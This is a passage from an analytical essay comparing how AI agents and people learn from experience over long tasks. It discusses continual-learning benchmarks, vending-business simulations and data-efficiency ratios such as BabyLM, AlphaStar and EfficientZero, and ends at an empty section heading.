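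Both results could be right if agents are getting much better at difficult work but still failing at some short tasks. The same thing happened with Opus 4.5, which set a record for its 50% horizon although its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The lag did not last on METR's test. By Naam's own account, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Failures on short tasks in a company may be harder to fix, because an agent can fail a ten-minute request by not knowing what the person meant or how the team usually does things, which a colleague who had been there for six months would often know without asking.

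## Tests of improvement over a series of tasks

An employee who has spent six months on a team can draw on hundreds of earlier tasks, while METR starts its agents fresh on every attempt. To measure how much earlier work helps an agent, a tester can give it the same task twice, once after a series of related tasks and once with no memory of them. The model and task are the same both times, so any difference in score comes from the experience or from luck. Several research groups built tests this way in 2026, and these tests come closer than any others to measuring long-horizon fluid intelligence.

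### A database with unexplained columns

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) has six series of tasks in which later tasks are easier for an agent that has learned from earlier ones. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. It gets no description of the database, and the researchers gave the tables and columns obscure names. For example, the electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, and a column called vrf shows whether a purchase was verified. Electronics prices are in cents, but prices for office products and musical instruments are in dollars.

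The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the fraction of those queries left unused. An agent that remembers the table and the column needs one query to count the verified electronics purchases and scores 0.93, while an agent that starts fresh might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database gains a new column with updated electronics prices, but the old column remains. The agent has to notice this change for itself. An agent that relies on its memory can run its old query, get no error message and give an outdated answer.

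The researchers accepted a series only if systems would start well below the maximum score, the tasks shared a structure that no model could have learned in training, and early tasks gave information useful for later ones. These criteria fix a weakness in tests based on task length, where a developer can raise a model's score by giving it more skill beforehand. Two or three specialists in the field then reviewed each series.

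### Gain and normalized gain

For each task t, let kₜ be the system's score when it keeps its earlier experience and fₜ its score when it starts fresh. The gain on that task is

gₜ = kₜ − fₜ

A task that is unusually hard for a system lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. To compare different kinds of work, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the system's average fresh score and the maximum:

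G = (k̄ − f̄) / (r_max − f̄)

Suppose the maximum score is 0.90. A system that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 gains 0.20 of a possible 0.50, or 40% of its headroom. A second system that rises from 0.78 to 0.80 gains 0.02 of a possible 0.12, or 17%. The first system learned more from its experience, even though the second scores higher.

Gain is related to the slope of a learning curve but is not the same thing. One agent might learn one useful fact from the first of 40 questions that raises its score by 0.20 on each of the others, then learn nothing more. A second agent's gain might grow steadily from zero to 0.40 by the last question. Both have an average gain of about 0.20, so telling them apart requires the whole curve. Only the second seems likely to keep improving over the next 400 questions.

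### How much the systems gained

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a method for retaining experience. The simplest method left the whole history in the model's input. In others, the model kept a notepad, or separate memory software stored and retrieved lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history had the highest normalized gain, at 25.4% (95% interval ±3.6 points). The same model in Claude Code came second with 23.9%.

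The six series vary widely around the average. The last column below is calculated from the paper's total scores and applies to Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history.

| Series | Tasks | What an agent can learn | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts for a furniture chain | 12 | Growth rates shared by stores and products | 71% |
| Questions about a database | 40 | Meanings of tables and columns | 25% |
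| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Bug fixes in two code projects | 19 | Where things are and how to test them | 23% |
| Studies of a fictional disease | 20 | What affects survival across all studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | 3% |

Without the sales forecasts, the average would be 16%. In the forecasting series, the agent receives one year of records from one store at a time. The company deletes older records, but the agent keeps its own files. An agent that saves every batch soon has several times as much data as one that starts fresh, and it can fit an ordinary statistical model to all of it. The agent does benefit from experience, but the benefit depends more on good record keeping than on new insight.

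Poker requires more interpretation. One opponent calls every bet, so a player who notices this should bet heavily with strong hands and stop bluffing. Sonnet 4.6 played fairly well from the start but hardly improved with 120 hands of experience.

Even an ideal learner would capture less than 100% of the headroom. A perfect score in the radio series requires listing all 13 channels from the first scan, although some of them do not appear until much later. In the database series, it requires answering every question without any exploratory queries. So 25% of the headroom is more than 25% of what could be learned. How much more is unknown, because the researchers did not report how people do on the same series.

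### Whole histories and dedicated memory

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of most of their comparisons, but not all:

| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – |

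Mem0, which stores short memories and retrieves the ones that seem relevant, performed as well as using the whole history when both used GPT-5.4. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained less than half as much and cost more than three times as much to run.

The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page covers the same 12 systems but gives somewhat different figures. The two best systems tie at 24.1%, Mem0 scores 22.4% against 18.9% for GPT-5.4 with its whole history, and GPT-5.4 with a notepad scores 15.6%, twice the paper's figure. The percentages in the tables above come from the paper. On either set of figures, the evidence that no system learned very much is stronger than the evidence against memory software.

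The test also favored whole histories because each series was fairly short. Months of work would not fit in any current context window, so a system would have to choose what to keep. How it organizes what it keeps can also greatly affect its performance. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that performs several recurring kinds of code repair. When the agent retrieved only lessons from the same kind of repair, its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one shared memory and 0.055 higher than a memory that never changed, which implies that updating a shared memory was slightly worse than not updating memory at all.

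*SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models across several harnesses and memory systems and found that the models also differed widely in how well they used the same memory. A gain is therefore specific to the combination of model, harness and memory, and a developer who changes one of them needs to measure the gain again.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Agents often failed to learn from information still available to them. Asawa and colleagues report that systems commonly formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes similar harm from outdated memories when a coding agent carried knowledge from one level of a game into the next.

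One agent in the sales series made the opposite mistake and let the latest round outweigh several years of evidence about New York. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame there, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its overall score barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936. In the next round it decided that it had underestimated demand for the same product and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580.

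In the disease series, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients after each study. The fifteenth study did not measure the characteristics that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had measured them, but the agent decided that those groups belonged to a different study. It gave all 28 the same estimate and earned almost no credit.

To avoid these mistakes, the agents needed to judge how far to trust an old lesson, how much weight to give a new result, and when evidence from one situation applied to another. A larger memory would not have prevented any of the mistakes. People also find such judgments hard, and only a test with human participants could show whether people make them better than the agents do.

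### Hints, answers and worked procedures

A low gain can also mean that the tasks had little in common. If an agent fixes a spreadsheet and then translates a poem, the first task should not help with the second. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, criticizes many tests of lifelong learning for putting tasks in a row without analyzing how they are related. It uses controlled series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning, in which parts of earlier solutions are useful in later tasks. A tester who knows which earlier solution should help can tell whether the agent failed to learn or had nothing useful to learn.

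*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controls the earlier experience differently. A model works through seven story puzzles in a row. For each one, it reads the beginning of a strange story, asks up to 20 questions to work out what really happened, and then receives the solution. At first it also sees most or all of an example dialogue about the current story, but this hint shrinks until the seventh story comes with none. The researchers compare the model's score on the seventh story with its score on the same story when it has seen no others.

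What should carry over is a way of asking questions. In one story, someone has mistaken one object for another, so a good lesson would be to ask early on whether an important object is really what it seems. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | No earlier stories | After six stories | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | +12.6 (+7.4 to +20.0) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | +5.9 (−1.3 to +14.3) |
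| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | +4.1 (−0.8 to +9.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 44.4 | +2.8 (−2.6 to +9.8) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 (−22.5 to +4.3) |

Only Qwen clearly benefited, capturing about 17% of its headroom. The others may have learned something too, but with seven stories the test can reliably detect only gains of at least roughly 10 to 15 points. Cheng and colleagues also emphasize that scores fell steeply as the hints disappeared. That is weaker evidence of poor learning, because a hint gives away part of the current story, so even an excellent learner would score lower without it.

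The second AhaBench test teaches a calculation. The model tries a mathematical programming problem, receives some help, and then tries another problem of the same kind with different numbers. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems when the help included an explanation and working code, but only 6% when it was just the correct answer. All seven models did better with the explanation and code than with the answer alone, by 32 to 90 percentage points.

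The gap shows that these models could adapt a procedure much more easily than they could reconstruct one. It does not show that they learn worse than people, since there is little in a single number to indicate how to calculate it. For GPT-5.4, the answer alone may not have helped. Among the 23 problems it finished under every condition, its success rate rose from 57% with no teaching to 74% with the answer. But it left more problems unfinished after seeing an answer, and if those count as failures, it solved 17 of 50 problems in both conditions.

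### A year of running a business

AhaBench's third test puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and collects cash, and it can learn from the results which products sell and which ones fit the machine. When Cheng and colleagues left out disruptions such as faults and fraudulent messages, average profits over five runs developed as follows:

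| Model | Daily profit, first 90 days | Daily profit, last 90 days | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12.80 | $14.84 | $5,530 |
| GPT-5.4 | $5.69 | $7.67 | $2,643 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $5.89 | $2.86 | $1,972 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | −$3.34 | $2.83 | $495 |

Doubao kept buying products that were too big for the machine's small slots. In three runs it eventually found a workable way to stock the machine and recovered, and in the other two it went bankrupt. Kimi started well but gradually restocked less and waited more. These patterns would not be visible from the final profits alone.

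Rising profits don't necessarily show that the model is learning on the job, because a business also earns more once it has more cash and a full machine. The model has little chance to learn over long periods, since it sees only the current state of the business and summaries of its last eight steps. A lesson from March can influence a decision in June only if it left some trace in the business, such as the choice of products in stock. The test therefore measures steady management more than the ability to learn from experience.

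With disruptions included, GLM 5.1 made the most money, at $2,884 (95% interval $2,436 to $3,332). Claude Opus 4.6 made $2,834, but its results varied widely, with an interval of $824 to $4,844. GPT-5.4 made $338, and its interval includes a small loss.

Cheng and colleagues modeled their simulator on Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results on the second version. Starting with $500, Fable 5 finished the simulated year with $5,680 in its best run, slightly less than the $5,787 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on most other tests, so its greater general skill evidently did not help much here. Vending-Bench manages the model's context in its own way, which may have kept Fable 5 from using its memory as well as it could.

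### Newer models

Fable 5 did show an advantage in using notes. Anthropic let models save notes in files while playing Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build a deck and usually lose many times before they win. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic said that Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times more often. The larger gain suggests that models are getting better at learning from their own notes, but the ratio does not show how large either gain was. Gains of 3 points and 1 point would produce the same ratio as gains of 30 and 10.

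The same underlying model can still fail to check its memory. Anthropic's system card describes a case in which Mythos 5 risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. The card lists this among the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers.

The most recent comparison between keeping experience and starting fresh is *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave agents series of three to five related problems in machine learning and forecasting, with 30 minutes for each. They scored the final solution, and also averaged the score of the best solution so far over the 30 minutes, which rewards finding a good solution early. All scores are out of 100.

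| Model | Final score when starting fresh | Gain in final score | Gain averaged over the 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Experience helped every agent find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 found clearly better ones. Much of the time saved was in getting started. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier when it kept its experience. If that solution is worth about 70 points, having it for an extra 9.2 of the 30 minutes adds about 21 points to the average score, which is Kimi's entire gain. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at the first valid solution and subtracted its score, experience no longer helped any agent. The agents had learned how to set up the work, but apparently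 not how to improve a solution.

Stronger models may have had less left to learn in these problems. There was also some sign of accumulation. On artificial problems with a known shared structure, four of the five agents had a larger speed advantage on every later task than on the first. Most of the results come from a single pair of runs, so small differences between models mean little.

Qin and colleagues also had agents start fresh with either written lessons from earlier problems in the same series, lessons from an unrelated series, or no lessons. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated lessons improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. Some of the benefit of notes may therefore come from general advice or extra encouragement to plan, rather than from what the agent learned about the job. Without a comparison group given unrelated lessons, researchers could easily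 mistake this general benefit for learning about the job.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers much more realistic work. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, repairs it, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

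Those figures understate how well an agent does on the levels it reaches, because failing one level makes it fail all the later ones. An agent that passed a steady 76% of the levels it reached would pass about 47% of all levels and complete about 25% of the tasks, which is close to Opus 5's results. A steady pass rate on levels designed to get harder could mean that the agent was learning, or that the later levels were not much harder for it. A tester could check by starting a fresh agent at level four with the necessary files and comparing it with one that had worked through the first three levels. The benchmark makes this possible, but its main comparison concerns a second attempt. Feedback and one chance to revise raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, which measures the value of correction within a task more than learning across tasks.

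The results so far share a few limitations. The models had fixed weights, and the longest series take an agent far less than a month. None of the comparisons between agents that kept their experience and agents that started fresh included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the 12 systems on Snorkel AI's leaderboard are all older than those. Snorkel AI says it is working on human results for some of its series, but has not published them.

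### An experiment with people

A direct comparison of people and AI systems needs a job that nobody has done before, such as handling billing disputes for an invented company with its own products, rules and difficult customers. The job could last eight weeks, and the rules could change in week five. Both groups would handle the same cases in the same order, get the same feedback, and be allowed to keep notes.

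Experimenters can't erase a person's memory to find out how she would have done without it, but they could recruit extra people at the start, randomly choose some to begin in week one, and hold the rest in reserve. On the first day of weeks two, four and eight, a new group from the reserve would handle the same cases as the veterans who began in week one. The human gain in week eight would be the veterans' average score on its first day minus the newcomers'. Both groups have similar general education and experience, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of what people knew beforehand.

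The AI systems should be tested the same way. One copy would keep its experience for eight weeks, and fresh copies would start on the same days as the human newcomers. Each fresh copy should keep what it learns during its first day, because the human newcomers will. Otherwise, the measured gain would include adaptation within a day for the AI systems but not for the humans.

The number of people needed depends on how much their scores vary. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.10 between veterans and newcomers four times out of five would take about 36 people in each group. The veterans would work 11,520 hours and the three groups of newcomers 864. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $620,000. The experimenters would also have to keep track of veterans who quit, because if the slowest learners left first, the scores of those who remained would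 make people look better than they are.

The most informative result would be the two gain curves, plotted weekly as shares of headroom. If the AI curve rose quickly and leveled off in week two while the human curve kept rising, that would be strong evidence of the difference the forecasters describe. If both curves had the same shape, the difference would be much smaller than they think, at least for this job. The change in week five would show which group was quicker to give up lessons that no longer applied.

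For a small additional cost, the experimenters could give some of the human and AI newcomers handover notes written by the human veterans. If the notes brought fresh AI copies up to the veterans' level, the AI systems' main weakness would be drawing lessons from experience rather than applying them. If the notes didn't help people or AI systems much, most of what the veterans had learned would be hard to write down.

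## Why people may learn more from less experience

Nobody has run that eight-week experiment. The belief that people learn more from less experience rests mainly on older comparisons of how much practice a person and an AI system each needed to become good at something. The AI system often needed thousands of times as much. But these ratios depend heavily on what counts as practice, and some shrink a great deal when the comparison is fairer.

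### Words heard and words read

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. NVIDIA's model trained on roughly 15 trillion words, which is 150,000 times the child's total even when that total is rounded up to 100 million.

The ratio used to be much smaller. BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on just over 3 billion words, about 30 times a child's total. Warstadt and colleagues put the usual ratio at 1,000 to 10,000 for models from 2023 and earlier. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel compares the roughly 200 million words a person encounters by adulthood with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. A training set of 100 trillion tokens would give a ratio of 500,000. The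 ratio grew because developers kept adding text, so its growth doesn't show that today's models are worse learners than BERT.

These figures compare how much language a child and a model received, but the two did not learn the same things from it. For example, the model can discuss tax law in Portuguese, while a 12-year-old who has heard 84 million words of English cannot. BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison. Contestants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, with more than half of them from speech. The organizers then test the model's grammar and understanding. In the first contest, the best models outscored Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words.

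So a network can learn a good deal of English from about as many words as a child encounters. Its training isn't quite like a child's, though, because the rules let contestants train on the same text many times. The tests also cover much less than a 12-year-old can do with language. Many contestants tried ordering the material from easy to hard, as a school would, but this mostly didn't help. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the contest's larger scientific aim as finding out which features of children's learning matter by building them into models one at a time.

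### Hours of play

A frequently cited ratio comes from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. According to one calculation, AlphaStar used more than 2,500 times as much practice as a human professional. The calculation divides AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice by 23 years, a deliberately generous allowance for a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35.

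Both numbers are doubtful. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training 12 agents in parallel for 44 days. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Knoche, 2026) uses that paper's figures on training speed to estimate 13,300 years of play for all the agents combined, or about 1,100 years each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version, gives up to 200 years per agent. Vinyals also mentioned roughly 200 years for the later version, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. For humans, 23 years of nonstop play is about 200,000 hours, but a professional who has practiced for 10,000 hours has played for only 1.1 years.

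| AlphaStar's practice | Ratio to 23 years | Ratio to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 years | 2,600 | 53,000 |
| 13,300 years (all 12 agents) | 580 | 12,000 |
| 1,100 years (one agent) | 48 | 960 |
| 200 years (one agent) | 9 | 175 |

A professional's practice hours don't include the hours her opponents spent practicing, so it is fairer to compare them with the practice of a single agent. If she practiced for about 10,000 hours, AlphaStar needed between 175 and 960 times as much experience.

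Most of that experience went into the last part of AlphaStar's improvement. Each agent began by imitating nearly a million recorded human games, about 18 years of play, and this alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players. The centuries of trial and error then raised it above 99.8%. AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that they did not directly measure how well it would play against opponents who faced it repeatedly.

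Later systems needed far less play. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond to its actions and plans its moves with those predictions. It had about two hours with each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games, but the results varied enormously:

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 |
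|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,500 | 62,000 |
| Demon Attack | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| Seaquest | 42,000 | 2,000 |
| Private Eye | 70,000 | 100 |

EfficientZero did best in fast games that reward the player constantly. It did badly in games where rewards come late or the player has to explore a large area first. People still beat every learning system in the comparison in nine of the games. A new job is more like a game with late rewards and a lot to explore, such as Private Eye, than a fast game with constant rewards, such as Asterix.

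People also learn these games much faster because they bring knowledge from outside them. Knoche describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. Players needed more than 20 minutes, up from less than two, and many fell back on memorizing moves. A learning program with no prior knowledge of such objects was mostly unaffected.

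Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, objected to using EfficientZero in this debate because such systems go over each real experience many times and also practice on imagined ones. If AlphaZero had played only 100 real games and 39,999,900 imagined ones, Byrnes would still count all 40 million when describing how it learns. The objection is fair if the goal is to compare the system with a brain. But for an agent that sees four quarterly book closings a year, imagined practice would be a good way to learn more from each one.

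### What counts as experience

Driving shows how much the answer depends on this choice. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts a teenager's 100 hours or less with the millions of hours logged by Waymo's driverless cars. According to Knoche, by 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million and 400 million hours, or 400,000 and 20 million times as much as 20 hours of driving practice. These ratios fall to about 85 and 4,300 if the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has spent awake are also counted.

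Those ratios are still large, but the cars are also limited to small networks, which generally need more data to reach the same skill. The network has to fit on a computer in the car, and the one in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes replies that size is not the main problem, because no existing general-purpose learning program could become a competent driver after 18 years of games, videos and books followed by 30 hours in a car. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried this or the training Byrnes describes.

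A child also takes in far more than words. Knoche estimates that an optic nerve carries about 10 million bits a second and that the second eye adds only about 20% more information. Over 200 million waking seconds, up to the age of 12, this comes to

10⁷ × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 4 bits per token. By this measure, the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

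Most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, however. An hour of looking at the same classroom provides little more information than the first minute. Patel estimates all sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Knoche's method gives the equivalent of 600 trillion by age 12, more than a thousand times as many.

Blind people provide better evidence than either number. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except where sight is directly relevant. If the quantity of visual data made people efficient learners, blind people would be at an enormous disadvantage. Touch, movement and conversation could still matter a great deal, because blind children have those too.

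The human genome is far too small to contain anything like a trained model, though some people would also count evolution as training. Its roughly 3 billion letters take up 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the 550 billion weights of NVIDIA's model take up 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each, nearly 1,500 times as much. The genome also doesn't collect what individuals learn. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation.

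Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the learner and good goals to guide its learning. AI researchers also search for such settings by trial and error, and nobody counts their failed experiments as part of a model's training data. Evolution may well be why people learn efficiently, but they are still efficient learners.

### Learning after the training is over

A new employee has already had a childhood and an education, and a released model has already been pretrained. The fair comparison for learning a new job is therefore between an educated adult and a fully trained model, counting only the experience each gets after starting the job.

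In-context learning is the closest match to the employee's first hours. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes a similar case in small networks. After long, inefficient training, the networks could learn quickly from a few examples, but only within the domain they had trained on.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with a GPT model on the number game. Players see one or more numbers from a hidden category and judge which other numbers belong to it. Someone who sees only 16 might accept other powers of two, or numbers close to 16. People generalized from a single example roughly as an ideal statistical reasoner would. Given one example, the model rarely accepted any other number, and it needed several examples to do better. This may partly reflect caution, since accepting only the example avoids wrong guesses.

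Findings that people learn from less experience than AI systems can quickly become outdated. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern, lists other comparisons in which people or animals and networks learned from similar amounts of data. In one, a model learned an unfamiliar language from a book, and in another, researchers compared the vision of chickens raised in virtual reality with that of a neural network. Gwern concludes that networks are roughly as good as brains at learning from small amounts of data, which makes it even more puzzling that they need so much data in pretraining.

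Patel argues that models still learn inefficiently after pretraining. An experienced programmer does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel adds that a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice problem, though NVIDIA's model made only 16. The hiring also doesn't prove that a model needs so many experts to become competent, because a company with a billion users can afford to pay for small improvements.

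Much of the disagreement probably arises because Patel's examples concern changes to the weights, while the favorable results for AI systems mostly concern in-context learning. A single correction can still affect an employee's work a year later, but making a lesson permanent in a model's weights usually takes many examples.

### Too little practice at long tasks

The LessWrong discussion that included the phrase "long-horizon fluid intelligence" also contains several explanations for the gap. They could all be partly true, but they predict different results if AI developers start training on longer tasks.

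One participant thought the training data was enough to explain the difference. A model learns to predict trillions of tokens and then practices on perhaps ten million short tasks, such as puzzles and bug fixes. After its release, it does badly when asked to rebuild a video game or do original research, because that requires learning and adapting for days, which it has never had to do before.

The argument depends on the premises that training contained almost no long tasks and that practice at long tasks is what makes a learner good at them. NVIDIA's limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt supports the first premise, at least for that model. If the second is also right, training on week-long tasks should help models learn over a week, even in fields where they have had no long practice. The growth of time horizons fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because added skill also lengthens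 time horizons.

Practice on long tasks is also slow to collect. If each attempt takes five days and the developer updates the model's weights after each round of attempts, 90 days allow only 18 updates, compared with 2,160 if each attempt takes an hour. Running more attempts at once makes each update more reliable but does not increase the number of updates.

### A year-long project after eight-hour ones

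Another participant disputed the second premise. Suppose a person's entire schooling consisted of hard, varied projects that took about eight hours each. She then starts a year-long project, with no coaching and no practice on projects of intermediate length. The participant argued that she would struggle at first but would probably work out how to proceed and succeed, using only feedback from the project itself. If so, a lack of practice on long projects cannot be the main reason that models fail.

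In reply, a former philosophy teacher said that many of their college students had written only short essays of about three paragraphs, which seemed to be part of why they struggled with long papers that required serious reading and thought. People who do research projects well have usually completed at least a few of similar length. The teacher agreed that a few were enough, but thought this was because people learn efficiently from data in general, not because of anything special about long tasks.

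That concession undermines much of the original argument. If a person needs three long projects and a model would need thousands, the difference comes more from general efficiency than from missing practice. The students' trouble also shows only that first attempts tend to go badly. A year has about 250 working days, so the person in the thought experiment could waste the first 20 and still have 230 left to use what she learned. An AI agent has the same opportunity, but it benefits only if it learns enough from its own bad first month.

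The thought experiment has a weakness too, because nobody's life consists only of eight-hour projects. By age 20, most people have saved up for something, learned a sport or an instrument, and kept a friendship going through a few quarrels. These may be the few long examples a person needs, and we have never observed anyone who lacks them. A developer could run the equivalent experiment on a model by training it only on tasks of up to eight hours, giving it a much longer project and a place to keep notes, and measuring whether it worked better in the fourth week than in the first.

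### A better way of learning

Those who find the thought experiment convincing tend to conclude that people have a better general learning process than AI systems do. In their view, an AI system can also learn from a long project while working on it, but it learns too little from each result for this to help much. If that is right, training on longer tasks will make models better at the kinds of work they practiced but will hardly change how quickly they improve at an unfamiliar job.

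The tests of improvement over a series of tasks give this view some support, since agents often kept a wrong belief even though the evidence against it was still in their input. But Claude Fable 5 benefited more from its notes than its predecessor did. This counts against the view, because ordinary progress in training seems to have improved how well models use their own experience, at least in one card game.

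What the better process might consist of is less clear. Brain size is one candidate. Knoche cites an estimate of 150 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, or about 270 for each of the weights in NVIDIA's model. Larger networks do learn more from the same data. The Chinchilla study, published by DeepMind in 2022, described the relationship with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

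where L is the loss, or prediction error, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The study estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When a developer balances size and data to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computing, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

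Patel, who rounds this to 10, concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions. The saving is larger for a model trained on more data than this balance calls for, as many now are, but it is still far smaller than the gap. Patel's conclusion holds only if the formula still applies at sizes nobody has tried and to abilities other than predicting text. Even small models already predict text better than people do. Gwern speculates that an extremely large network, trained briefly and in large steps on a small but varied set of data, would memorize little and generalize in much the same way as people.

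People may also learn more from less experience because they can practice in imagination. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned a simulation of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practiced inside it. It learned to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training. Language models do not yet have a simulated world as broad as the work they do. Knoche and Byrnes agree that this is an important gap. Knoche expects familiar methods to close it with much more computing, whereas Byrnes thinks researchers have yet to discover the kind of algorithm the brain uses.

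The brain may not have a better rule for adjusting its connections than the standard method used to train artificial networks. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but so far these have worked no better in artificial networks. Developers have also had little reason to use data more efficiently while more text was easy to get. In one 2025 experiment that Knoche describes, a model wrote new documents based on pairs of related documents in its own training data. Training on both the original and new documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced.

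### Strong reasoning only near the training topics

Another explanation concerns the subject of a task rather than its length. Pretraining gives a model very broad knowledge but only a weak ability to learn from its input. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then adds strong, genuine reasoning, but only on topics close to those in training. On other topics, the model still has only the weak ability it got from pretraining. By contrast, a bright newcomer to a subject can often reason well about it before knowing much about it.

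On this view, training agents on longer tasks would make them good at long projects in the fields they were trained in, but they would remain mediocre elsewhere. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* considers a future in which METR's time horizon reaches a month and companies have the equivalent of an extremely good team of assistants, but still no substitute for a senior AI researcher.

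Success inside OpenAI varies widely by type of work, and Claude Opus 5 improved much less on a little-known set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. The market for expert examples that Patel describes makes sense if developers have to add skills one at a time. But all of this could also happen if models simply had more skill in some fields than in others. To support the explanation, a researcher would have to show that models learn new material more slowly in fields where they had less training.

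Another participant thought that reinforcement learning teaches much more widely useful habits, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking one's own work and knowing which methods to trust. These habits help most on long tasks, where small errors add up. A developer could test this by training a model on long software projects and checking whether it also improves at long accounting projects. If it does, the model had mainly lacked practice at long work, whereas improvement only at software would mean that the subject mattered more.

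### Drives inherited from evolution

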